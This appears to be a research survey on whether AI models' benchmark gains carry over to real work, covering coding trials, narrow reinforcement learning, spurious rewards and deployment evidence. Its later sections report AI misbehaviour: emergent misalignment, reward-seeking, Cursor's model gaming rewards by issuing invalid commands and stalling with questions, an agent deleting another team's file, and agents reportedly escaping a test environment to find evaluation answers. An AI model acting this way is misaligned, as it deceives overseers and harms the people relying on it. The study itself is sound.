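Among the five models METR's maintainers reviewed, the acceptance rate rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the pass rate on the tests. A straight line fitted to the pass rates by model release date rises by about 28 points a year, which implies that the acceptance rate rose by 18 or 19. Each point gained on the tests therefore corresponded to about two-thirds of a point in maintainer acceptance. Using METR's standard error of 5.5, the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 0.3 to just over 1. Without the correction for inconsistent judging, the estimate would be about 0.45.

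METR rightly regards its evidence on the rate of improvement as weak. When it kept only the models that had been the best available on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate. Maintainers did find more of the newest model's work acceptable than the oldest model's, which is evidence that acceptance improved over time.

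The best source on performance in use over a longer period should have been a repeat of the developer trial, which METR (2026) started in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part the first time now took 18% less time with AI, though the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

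By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also reduced participation. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. AI would have saved the most time on these tasks, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers.

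The change from a 19% slowdown to a speedup is what one would expect if better models do better work. But it can't be used to estimate how much work speeds up as models improve, because between the two trials developers also moved from chatting with a model to handing whole tasks to agents, and gained months of practice. Either change could have helped even if the models had not improved.

Epoch AI tracked 41 people who contribute to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the third quarter of 2025, contributors produced an estimated 12 or more hours' worth of work on 7.1% of their working days. By the second quarter of 2026, that share had risen to 25.1%. Epoch AI says this does not establish that AI caused the increase, because it had no comparison group working without AI. The share had also been 14.9% in the project's first few months, so part of the rise is a return to an earlier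 level.

Cognition published scores for eight models on both FrontierCode 1.1 and the harder version 2.0. These scores allow a cleaner comparison of models, though only between two versions of a benchmark.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
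| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Every model scores lower on the new version, but a straight line fitted to the eight pairs of scores has a slope of about 2.5, so models a few points apart on the old test are far apart on the new one. The older benchmark understated how much better the two leading models were at harder work, although benchmarks are more often criticized for exaggerating progress. A test can also understate differences when scores are near the top of its scale. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), SWE-2 narrowly beats Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, by 92.8% to 91.4%, but loses by 27.3% to 55.8% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.

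Cognition's own model, SWE-2, falls from third place on the company's old benchmark to sixth on the new one, which looks like the result of training too closely to one kind of test. But Cognition made SWE-2 by giving an existing model, Kimi K3, more reinforcement learning on coding, so the model can be compared before and after that training.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
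| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 |

The extra training raised SWE-2's score by 5.8 points on version 1.1 of Cognition's benchmark and by 6.2 points on the harder version 2.0, so its benefit was not confined to the older version. However, the trend across all eight models links a 5.8-point advantage on version 1.1 to an advantage of about 14 points on version 2.0, more than twice what SWE-2 gained. The training may have taught skills that carry over to harder coding tasks, but less widely than whatever makes Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra strong.

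In clinical terms, these are cognitive test results with no measure of functioning. To measure functioning, researchers would have to give maintainers changes by Kimi K3 and SWE-2 for the same bugs, without saying which model wrote each, and count how many more of SWE-2's changes the maintainers accept.

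## What narrow training changes in an AI model

Trials measure a drill's effect by comparing people who did it with people who did not. Comparing two released AI models is much less informative, because they usually differ in size, training data and much else besides how long they practised tasks like those in a benchmark. The equivalent of a drill trial is to train one model on something narrow and test it before and afterwards on tasks it did not practise.

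These experiments have a great advantage over clinical trials, because researchers can train identical copies of a model in different ways, so the groups don't differ at the start. The drawback is that a model has already read an enormous amount of text, and a test that looks new may resemble something from pretraining. Researchers can at least compare the new training tasks with the tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, some of them in mathematics, for shared passages, near-duplicates and problems with the same meaning. This kind of check catches test questions in the new training tasks, but not ones the model saw in pretraining.

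### From puzzles and games to mathematics

*Logic-RL* (2025) describes an experiment with "Knights and Knaves" puzzles, set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

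A program can generate any number of these puzzles, each with a single solution that another program can check. The model earned reward for answering correctly and for presenting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The researchers watched for tricks that earned reward without solving the puzzle, and changed the scoring rules when they found one.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on about 5,000 puzzles. Its average score on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. It also improved on two American school mathematics competitions it had not practised, by 125% on the harder one (AIME) and 38% on the easier one (AMC). These are relative gains, which can make a small change in score sound large. For example, a model that goes from solving 4% of problems to solving 9% has improved by 125%.

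Games can have a similar effect. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by having it play Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, against copies of itself. The training raised its scores by 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning, although it included no mathematics problems. Another copy, trained to imitate 25,000 games played by an expert, improved less.

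Poker and school algebra may share the kind of abstract element that Perkins and Salomon allow, even though they seem as far apart as chess and politics. Liu's team found that the poker-trained model worked through cases one at a time and calculated expected values, habits that also help with mathematics. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, it helps to assume something and look for a contradiction, as mathematicians constantly do.

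Narrow training can improve a model's results on tasks that look quite different from the practised one, which is rare in brain-training studies of people. But these gains are much smaller than those on the practised task, and the tests still resemble the practice in form, since both consist of short written problems with definite answers.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Mathematics is the most popular subject for this kind of training because a program can easily check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models that had done well on mathematics benchmarks. They wanted to see whether the models were also better at other reasoning, such as coding and planning, and at tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions.

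They compared the gains with a "transferability index". In simplified form,

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{relative gain on the other tasks}}{\text{relative gain in mathematics}}.$$

If a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60, a gain of 50%, and its coding score rises from 50 to 55, a gain of 10%, the index is 10 divided by 50, or 0.2. A negative index means that the model got better at mathematics and worse at the other tasks. In some of the models, the gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks, but in many they did not.

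This comparison has the usual weakness of comparing released models, so Huan's team also ran an experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics only. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and another by imitation, which meant fine-tuning it on worked solutions from a stronger model. Both got better at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while the one trained by imitation often lost some of its general abilities.

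The likely reason is that imitation changes more of the model. A worked solution from another model contains phrasing and steps that the model being trained would rarely produce, and fine-tuning has to adjust many numbers to make them likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces all the attempts itself, and training only makes some of them more common. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) supports this explanation. It found that models forgot more when their answers to the new task moved further from what they would originally have written, and that reinforcement learning tended to move those answers less.

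A model can forget less than another without transferring more. If it kept all its old abilities but gained nothing outside mathematics, its index would be zero, which is still better than that of a model that got worse. The experiment also compared pure forms of the two methods, whereas developers who fine-tune on worked solutions can mix in ordinary conversation and other material to limit the loss of other abilities. The experiment is good evidence that the training method matters when the material is the same, but weaker evidence that imitation always fails.

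### Drawing out what the model already knew

According to a rival account, this kind of training teaches a model very little. Pretraining has already given it the ability, and reinforcement learning makes it use that ability more often.

A model gives different answers when it tries the same problem several times. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

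$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 100 attempts include a success about 87% of the time. Training that raised the success rate to 80% would therefore look like a new ability in a test that allowed one attempt, but would make little difference in a test that allowed 100. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals solved more of the problems when both had many attempts. There are exceptions. After much longer training on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, there were some problems that a small model solved every time and the original had never solved in any number of attempts.

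In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and varied only what earned the reward, including some rewards that carried no information. They tested the model on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
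| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards handed out at random | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the 29-point gain that came from correct rewards. Training with random rewards is close to the control group that Gobet and Sala wanted for brain-training trials, because it removes only what is being tested. If we treat it as that control, most of the gain came from something other than learning which answers were right.

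The result depends heavily on the model. Rewards that helped Qwen often did little for Llama and OLMo models. Unusually, Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing computer code without running it, and its answers that use code this way are more accurate. The share of such answers rose from 65% before training to more than 90% afterwards, even when the rewards were useless.

It is odd that random rewards should push a model in any consistent direction. The training method in these experiments samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer against the rest of its group:

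$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{spread of rewards in the group}}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If rewards are random, every kind of answer has an average advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel out.

One explanation is a limit called clipping. To keep training stable, the method stops rewarding a change once the probability of a piece of text has moved by more than a set proportion, often about 20%, in one step. A piece of text with a probability of 80% can then gain 16 percentage points, while one with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2. The limit therefore favours text the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. It also warns that making a model less varied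 can leave it stuck on poor solutions, so reducing variety is no substitute for real rewards.

The other explanation is that the model had memorized test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could complete the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. On a test published after the model's release, it could not do this at all. On newly written arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved its performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions the model had learned to solve.

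*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues against contamination because its training problems do not appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. The model may still have seen the test problems, which matters more for memorised answers. Contamination is also compatible with the clipping explanation, since clipping could make the model do more of what it already tends to do, which for Qwen on familiar problems happens to produce right answers. The new arithmetic problems are the best evidence so far, and they suggest that real learning requires rewards that depend on whether answers are correct.

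This weakens the puzzle and poker results somewhat, because both used Qwen models. To find out how much of Logic-RL's mathematics gain came from learning to solve the puzzles, someone would have to train another copy of the model on the same puzzles with random rewards. If that copy improved as much at mathematics, learning to solve the puzzles would have contributed nothing to the gain.

Whether training created an ability or only made it reliable affects what developers should expect from further training. If training mainly draws out existing knowledge, it will help most in subjects that pretraining covered well but where scores are still low, and the gains will eventually stop. The difference might not matter to users, since a model that solves a problem only 2% of the time is of little use to them.

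### Practice with the format of a test

Training that draws out knowledge a model already has can also distort comparisons between models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined a form of benchmark-optimised training that uses no leaked test questions. A model that has seen thousands of multiple-choice questions will do better on a multiple-choice test than an equally knowledgeable model that has seen few.

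Researchers compared dozens of models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and about 17 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. The newer models' advantage disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same set of practice questions for each test, which suggests that the advantage came from training for the tests rather than from better methods.

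They also looked at two other benchmarks on which the newer models had no such advantage. Evaluators usually score these by checking which ending the model assigns the highest probability, without presenting lettered options. When the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. The advantage came from the format, since the questions required the same knowledge either way.

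They correct for this by giving every model the same practice before testing it. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 55%, but after identical practice A scores 63% and B 68%. A scored higher at first because it was better prepared, although B had more potential. Psychologists do something similar when they give everyone a practice round before a memory test, so that nobody loses marks for misunderstanding the instructions.

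The corrected score is useful for judging whether one way of building models is better than another, which is not what most buyers want to know. Someone who uses a model as it comes will get A's 60%, not B's 68%, at least on work that resembles the test. Practice with a format also counts as a real improvement if the user's work has that format. This is often true of code that must pass a set of tests, but few jobs consist of multiple-choice questions.

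### When unwanted habits spread

Narrow training may carry over to other tasks in ways nobody wanted. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a coding request with insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open questions, about 20% of its answers did things like praise the enslavement of humans by AI or give harmful advice. The original model gave no such answers.

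The control experiment explains a good deal. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, fine-tuning on the same code did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to have picked up something more general than a coding habit, roughly that the assistant is the sort that harms people who trust it. In terms of transfer, the distance from Python code to opinions about humanity is enormous. But pretraining had already linked the two, since people who deceive others in one way often do so in other ways. (The questions were chosen to bring out the effect, so 20% is not a rate for ordinary use.)

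Reinforcement learning can make an unwanted behavior more common in a model without any examples of that behavior in training. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Soubki, Tan and Cranmer trained a very small Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with an answer suggested by another person, such as "D". The model earned reward only for a correct answer, whether or not it matched the suggestion. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right, from 10% to 90%, and trained the model on 1,600 questions at each rate. They then tested it on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. When at least half of the training suggestions had been right, the trained model followed nearly every wrong suggestion in the test.

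Copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, which may be why a weak model learned to do it. Soubki and colleagues describe the general process with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let *s* measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as copying the suggestion, and let *T* be the average of *s* over all the answers a model gives. Let *ω* be the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before. Then the change in the trait is

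$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \text{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The first term is positive when answers that show the trait tend to become more likely. The second term covers changes in a given answer's trait score. It is zero for a trait that anyone can judge from the answer alone. For example, an answer that copies the suggestion does so whichever version of the model wrote it.

An example with made-up numbers shows how an unrewarded trait can rise. Suppose a model copies the suggestion 40% of the time and is right in 75% of those cases. When it works out its own answer, it is right 25% of the time. Overall, 45% of its answers are correct. A training step now multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.22 and of every wrong answer by 0.82, which raises accuracy to about 55%. Copied answers made up 30% correct and 10% wrong, so their share becomes

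$$0.30 \times 1.22 + 0.10 \times 0.82 \approx 0.45.$$

Copying rose from 40% to 45% of answers in one step, although nothing in the reward rule referred to copying. Accuracy rose at the same time, so a developer who watched only the score would see nothing wrong.

The equation is true by definition, so it cannot be used to predict which traits will rise without first measuring which ones go along with reward. In a simplified simulation, Soubki's team confirmed that a trait rises when it goes with good answers and falls when it goes with bad ones. If no answer shows the trait at the start, training cannot increase it, however useful it would be. This is a mathematical version of the account that training draws out existing knowledge. Real language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so for them the limit is practical, not absolute.

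### Learning to please the grader

Attention to whatever hands out the reward goes with higher reward in almost every task. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means doing something that scores highly but that the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would score highly and acting on it. A program that steered a boat in endless circles to collect points in a racing game was hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A model that could rig a set of software tests, but doesn't because it decides a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

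*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 for reward-seeking. The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers used invented documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and that another authority, such as its users or developers, preferred something else, then checked which preference its behaviour followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more.

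The design separates doing what users want from doing what the grader rewards. In ordinary training, both lead to the same answer, so behaviour alone cannot show which one a model is following. All the versions came from the same run, so differences in size or pretraining cannot explain the trend, but this is still only one run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the effect may depend on details of o3's training. With one positive result and one negative, it is too early to say that reinforcement learning generally has this effect.

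OpenAI reported that by the end of the same kind of training, some versions wrote such elaborate reasoning about tests and grading that the researchers could not easily tell whether a model believed it was being evaluated. A model might also guess correctly that it was in a safety test, wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obedience, and follow dangerous instructions it should have refused.

A model that had learned to satisfy graders would do well on benchmarks, because every benchmark has a grader. In real work, the grader is often missing or is a person who has not said what they want. The model's benchmark scores would then overstate its performance in real work, even if no questions had leaked and no tests were faulty.

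Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often models cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

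| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Because these are released models, the table cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the cheating. It is evidence against such training making heavy cheating unavoidable, since models from the leading laboratories rarely cheat and Google's models range from 8% to 63%. A low rate is good for users, but it is weaker evidence about what a model has learned. By Meinke's definitions, a model that avoids cheating because it suspects a grader is checking for it is still seeking reward.

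Low rates in a test also do not rule out serious incidents. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The article also mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later engaged in more serious misconduct, which resembles the spread from insecure code.

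### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The obvious way to imitate embedding for a model is to train it on many kinds of task. A framework published in December 2026 suggests that this could have a side effect. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce "trait selection decomposition". It starts from the same question as Soubki's work, why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and puts numbers on the separate training pressures behind the change. It predicts that if the amount of computing stays fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. (An environment is a type of task together with its scoring rule.)

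*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same process, shows how variety could have this effect. Its reasoning runs as follows.

1. In each environment, a model can approach a task in one of two ways. It can use a local method, such as a trick for one type of puzzle, or it can reason about what the grader will reward.
2. Training makes the more successful approach more common. If *p* is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader, and the two approaches earn average rewards of $r_G$ and $r_L$, the core of the process resembles a standard equation from evolutionary theory, $dp/dt = p(1-p)(r_G - r_L)$.
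3. An approach improves with use, so whichever is more common also gets more practice. In a single environment, reasoning about the grader wins if it works better from the start, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the local method before that method takes over.
4. Practice in one environment carries over to others. A trick for one puzzle helps little elsewhere, whereas every environment has a grader. If skill at reasoning about graders carries over better, each added environment speeds up its improvement.
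5. Beyond some number of environments, reward-seeking takes over. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments this takes. In the toy model the relationship is close to a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting share multiplies the number needed by about the same factor.

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computing, enough for 100,000 training attempts. With 10 environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts at each, which is plenty for learning a separate trick for every one. With 10,000 environments, it gets 10 attempts at each, too few to learn much about any of them, but a habit that is useful everywhere still gets practice from all 100,000. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same argument, that training should favor widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more circumstances.

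*Physics of RL* acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. It treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and it assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't improve attempts that involve thinking about the grader. But a model that has guessed what the grader wants must still be able to do it. One commenter argued that if reward-seeking depends on skill at the specific task, the extra reasoning may be a disadvantage that training removes. Another suggested that motives tied to a particular setting might bring the best strategies to mind more readily than a general desire for reward.

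A third objection, the most relevant to transfer, is that many useful skills, such as arithmetic, also work everywhere. If the argument is right, varied training will favour general strategies, and most of these are ones the developer wants. Checking one's work, reading the instructions twice and looking for contradictions would all benefit just as reward-seeking does. Varied training is therefore still the better choice for transfer, but a developer cannot tell from rising scores alone which general strategy has spread. Højmark's method, which sets what the grader rewards against what the user wants, is one way to find out.

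### Method, variety, prior knowledge and distance

OpenAI has used the spread of habits to improve models' behaviour. For *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), its researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on varied, realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the improvement persisted when the models were pressured to behave badly. The mathematics experiments and the toy model both suggest that this kind of training should help.

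The effect of training also depends on what the model already knows. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and got the same broad improvement. They used 100 training steps, each with 32 situations and 16 attempts per situation. The effect was much weaker on two other models. They suspect that these newer models already behaved too well to improve much, and that the artificial training situations were too poor to teach them more. Results in the Spurious Rewards experiments also depended on the model family, so a result from one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another, even with identical training.

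It is hard to judge from these experiments how far the effects of training carry, because they mostly vary only one of Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions of distance, the kind of knowledge involved. That change can be large, as from poker to mathematics or, larger still, from insecure code to opinions about humanity, but the setting hardly changes. Whether the task is a puzzle, an equation or a question about ethics, the model gets a written prompt, answers it within minutes and receives a score. A person who trained on a clinic's computer and was then tested on the same computer would be in much the same position. None of these experiments gave the trained model and its untrained copy the same job and compared what the people who needed it done thought of the results.

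## What could play the part of rehabilitation for an AI system

Rehabilitation gives a patient a place to use a trained skill and people to help with it. An AI system could get something similar in three ways. Developers can train the model on realistic, varied work. A company can give the finished model tools, documents and memory for a particular job. The people who use the model can also change how they work. Only training changes the model itself, so evidence that one approach works is not evidence that the others do. For example, if coaching helps clinicians get more from an AI tool, that does not suggest realistic training would produce a better model.

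### Training on real work

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI. It trains its Composer models in simulated copies of its own product, with the same tools the models will have when people use them. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), scores on public benchmarks often correlate only loosely with how useful a model is, so the company tests its models on tasks from its own engineers' sessions. A typical task has a 390-character description and requires changing 181 lines of code. Descriptions in the public benchmarks Cursor compared are three to eight times as long, and typical fixes in two of them change 7 to 10 lines. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's tasks, well above earlier versions, but this is still a benchmark result.

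A simulation also leaves out the user. Another problem is that a model can sometimes detect whether its environment is fake, and behaves differently in training than in use, according to Cursor's Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Cursor therefore also trains on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The changes are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

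Training with real users did not stop Cursor's model from gaming its rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch when real people are waiting for the work. That is plausible when a model stops editing, but less so when its code looks fine and fails months later.

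An earlier Cursor model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by speaking up only when *p* is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. They gained mainly from fewer interruptions.

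The best-controlled case is a Meta experiment with a tool that suggests new wordings for an advertisement, reported in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). Meta took a model that had learned to imitate good examples and trained it further on which of two past wordings got more clicks, producing AdLlama. It then randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers to AdLlama or the original model for ten weeks. Those with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view, and the p-value of 0.03 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%. The experiment used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to measure well.

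*SalesLoop* (2026) reports that a system for ranking potential customers, trained on feedback about results, raised the number who bought by 4.7% in one Chinese province and 8.7% in another over 160 days. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, trained a model on its own service data. Its *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that one large customer's share of issues resolved rose overnight from 68% to 75%. The average advantage seems smaller, since the figures Intercom gave VentureBeat were 73.1% for the new model and 71.1% for two leading general models.

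Nearly all of these reports come from companies describing their own products, and companies have little reason to publish tests in which training on real use failed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data.

These results also don't show that embedding makes drills useful. Meta both trained and judged AdLlama on clicks, so its gain is improvement at the practised task rather than transfer. The nearest clinical equivalent is supported employment without exercises.

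### Equipment for a particular job

Researchers can test what equipment adds much more easily, because they can run the same model with and without it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models written instructions for a type of work, sometimes with scripts and worked examples. Experts had prepared these "skills" without reference to the particular test tasks. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and software, the average pass rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them.

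That average is probably too high for work in general. Li's team rejected candidate tasks where the instructions made no measurable difference, so the benchmark favours tasks where they matter. The gain also varied by field, from 28.8 points in natural science to 9.7 in mathematics, and depended on the software running the model. Without instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43% of tasks in Anthropic's software and 42% in OpenHands, an open alternative. With instructions, it passed 61% and 53%.

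When models wrote their own instructions, in three set-ups tested by Li's team, pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no instructions. Sometimes the model never found the instructions it had written, and sometimes it had written errors as if they were certain. Models can still produce useful instructions if these are tested and revised. *Skill∞* (2026) reports 60.7% on SkillsBench tasks with automatically optimised instructions, 56.4% with human-written ones and 45.5% with none. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), instructions compiled from a stronger model's checked work reliably helped weaker models in four of eight comparisons on banking tasks.

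Job-specific documents don't always help. Many software projects now include a file that tells AI agents how the project works. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects with such files. Files written by the developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and files written by a model lowered it by about 2. Both kinds of file raised costs by around a fifth, because the agents followed the instructions and did more exploring and testing.

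The two results are compatible. Expert instructions also helped relatively little with software tasks on SkillsBench, probably because models have already read a lot about programming. Gloaguen's team scored the work with automated tests, so a file could look useless even if it made a change more acceptable to maintainers.

Memory can help too. *REMORY* (2026) describes a memory component for long tasks, in which an agent has to condense what it has done so far. With everything else held constant, the component raised one model's score by 9.8 points on business workflows and 7.6 on professional tasks. In a small test on 24 office tasks, *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) found no reliable gain in completed tasks from stored memory, but users needed an average of 1.4 messages instead of 4.3 because they no longer had to explain everything again.

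### How people use it: the Penda Health clinics

The most detailed evidence on changing how people work comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In 2024 Penda gave the officers an AI assistant they could consult by clicking a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt it as AI Consult, which ran in the background of the medical record and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes at each stage. A green mark meant no concern, yellow meant optional advice, and red meant a warning the officer had to acknowledge before continuing.

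*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. For the other clinicians it ran silently, so the researchers could see which warnings it would have given. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

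In the first month, clinicians received training in the tool but no further encouragement. After that, Penda had respected colleagues coach them, tracked how often each one resolved red warnings, and told them how they compared with their peers.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI, first month | Reduction with AI, after active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
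| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The published figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it during the main period. That is a useful improvement, though the doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error.

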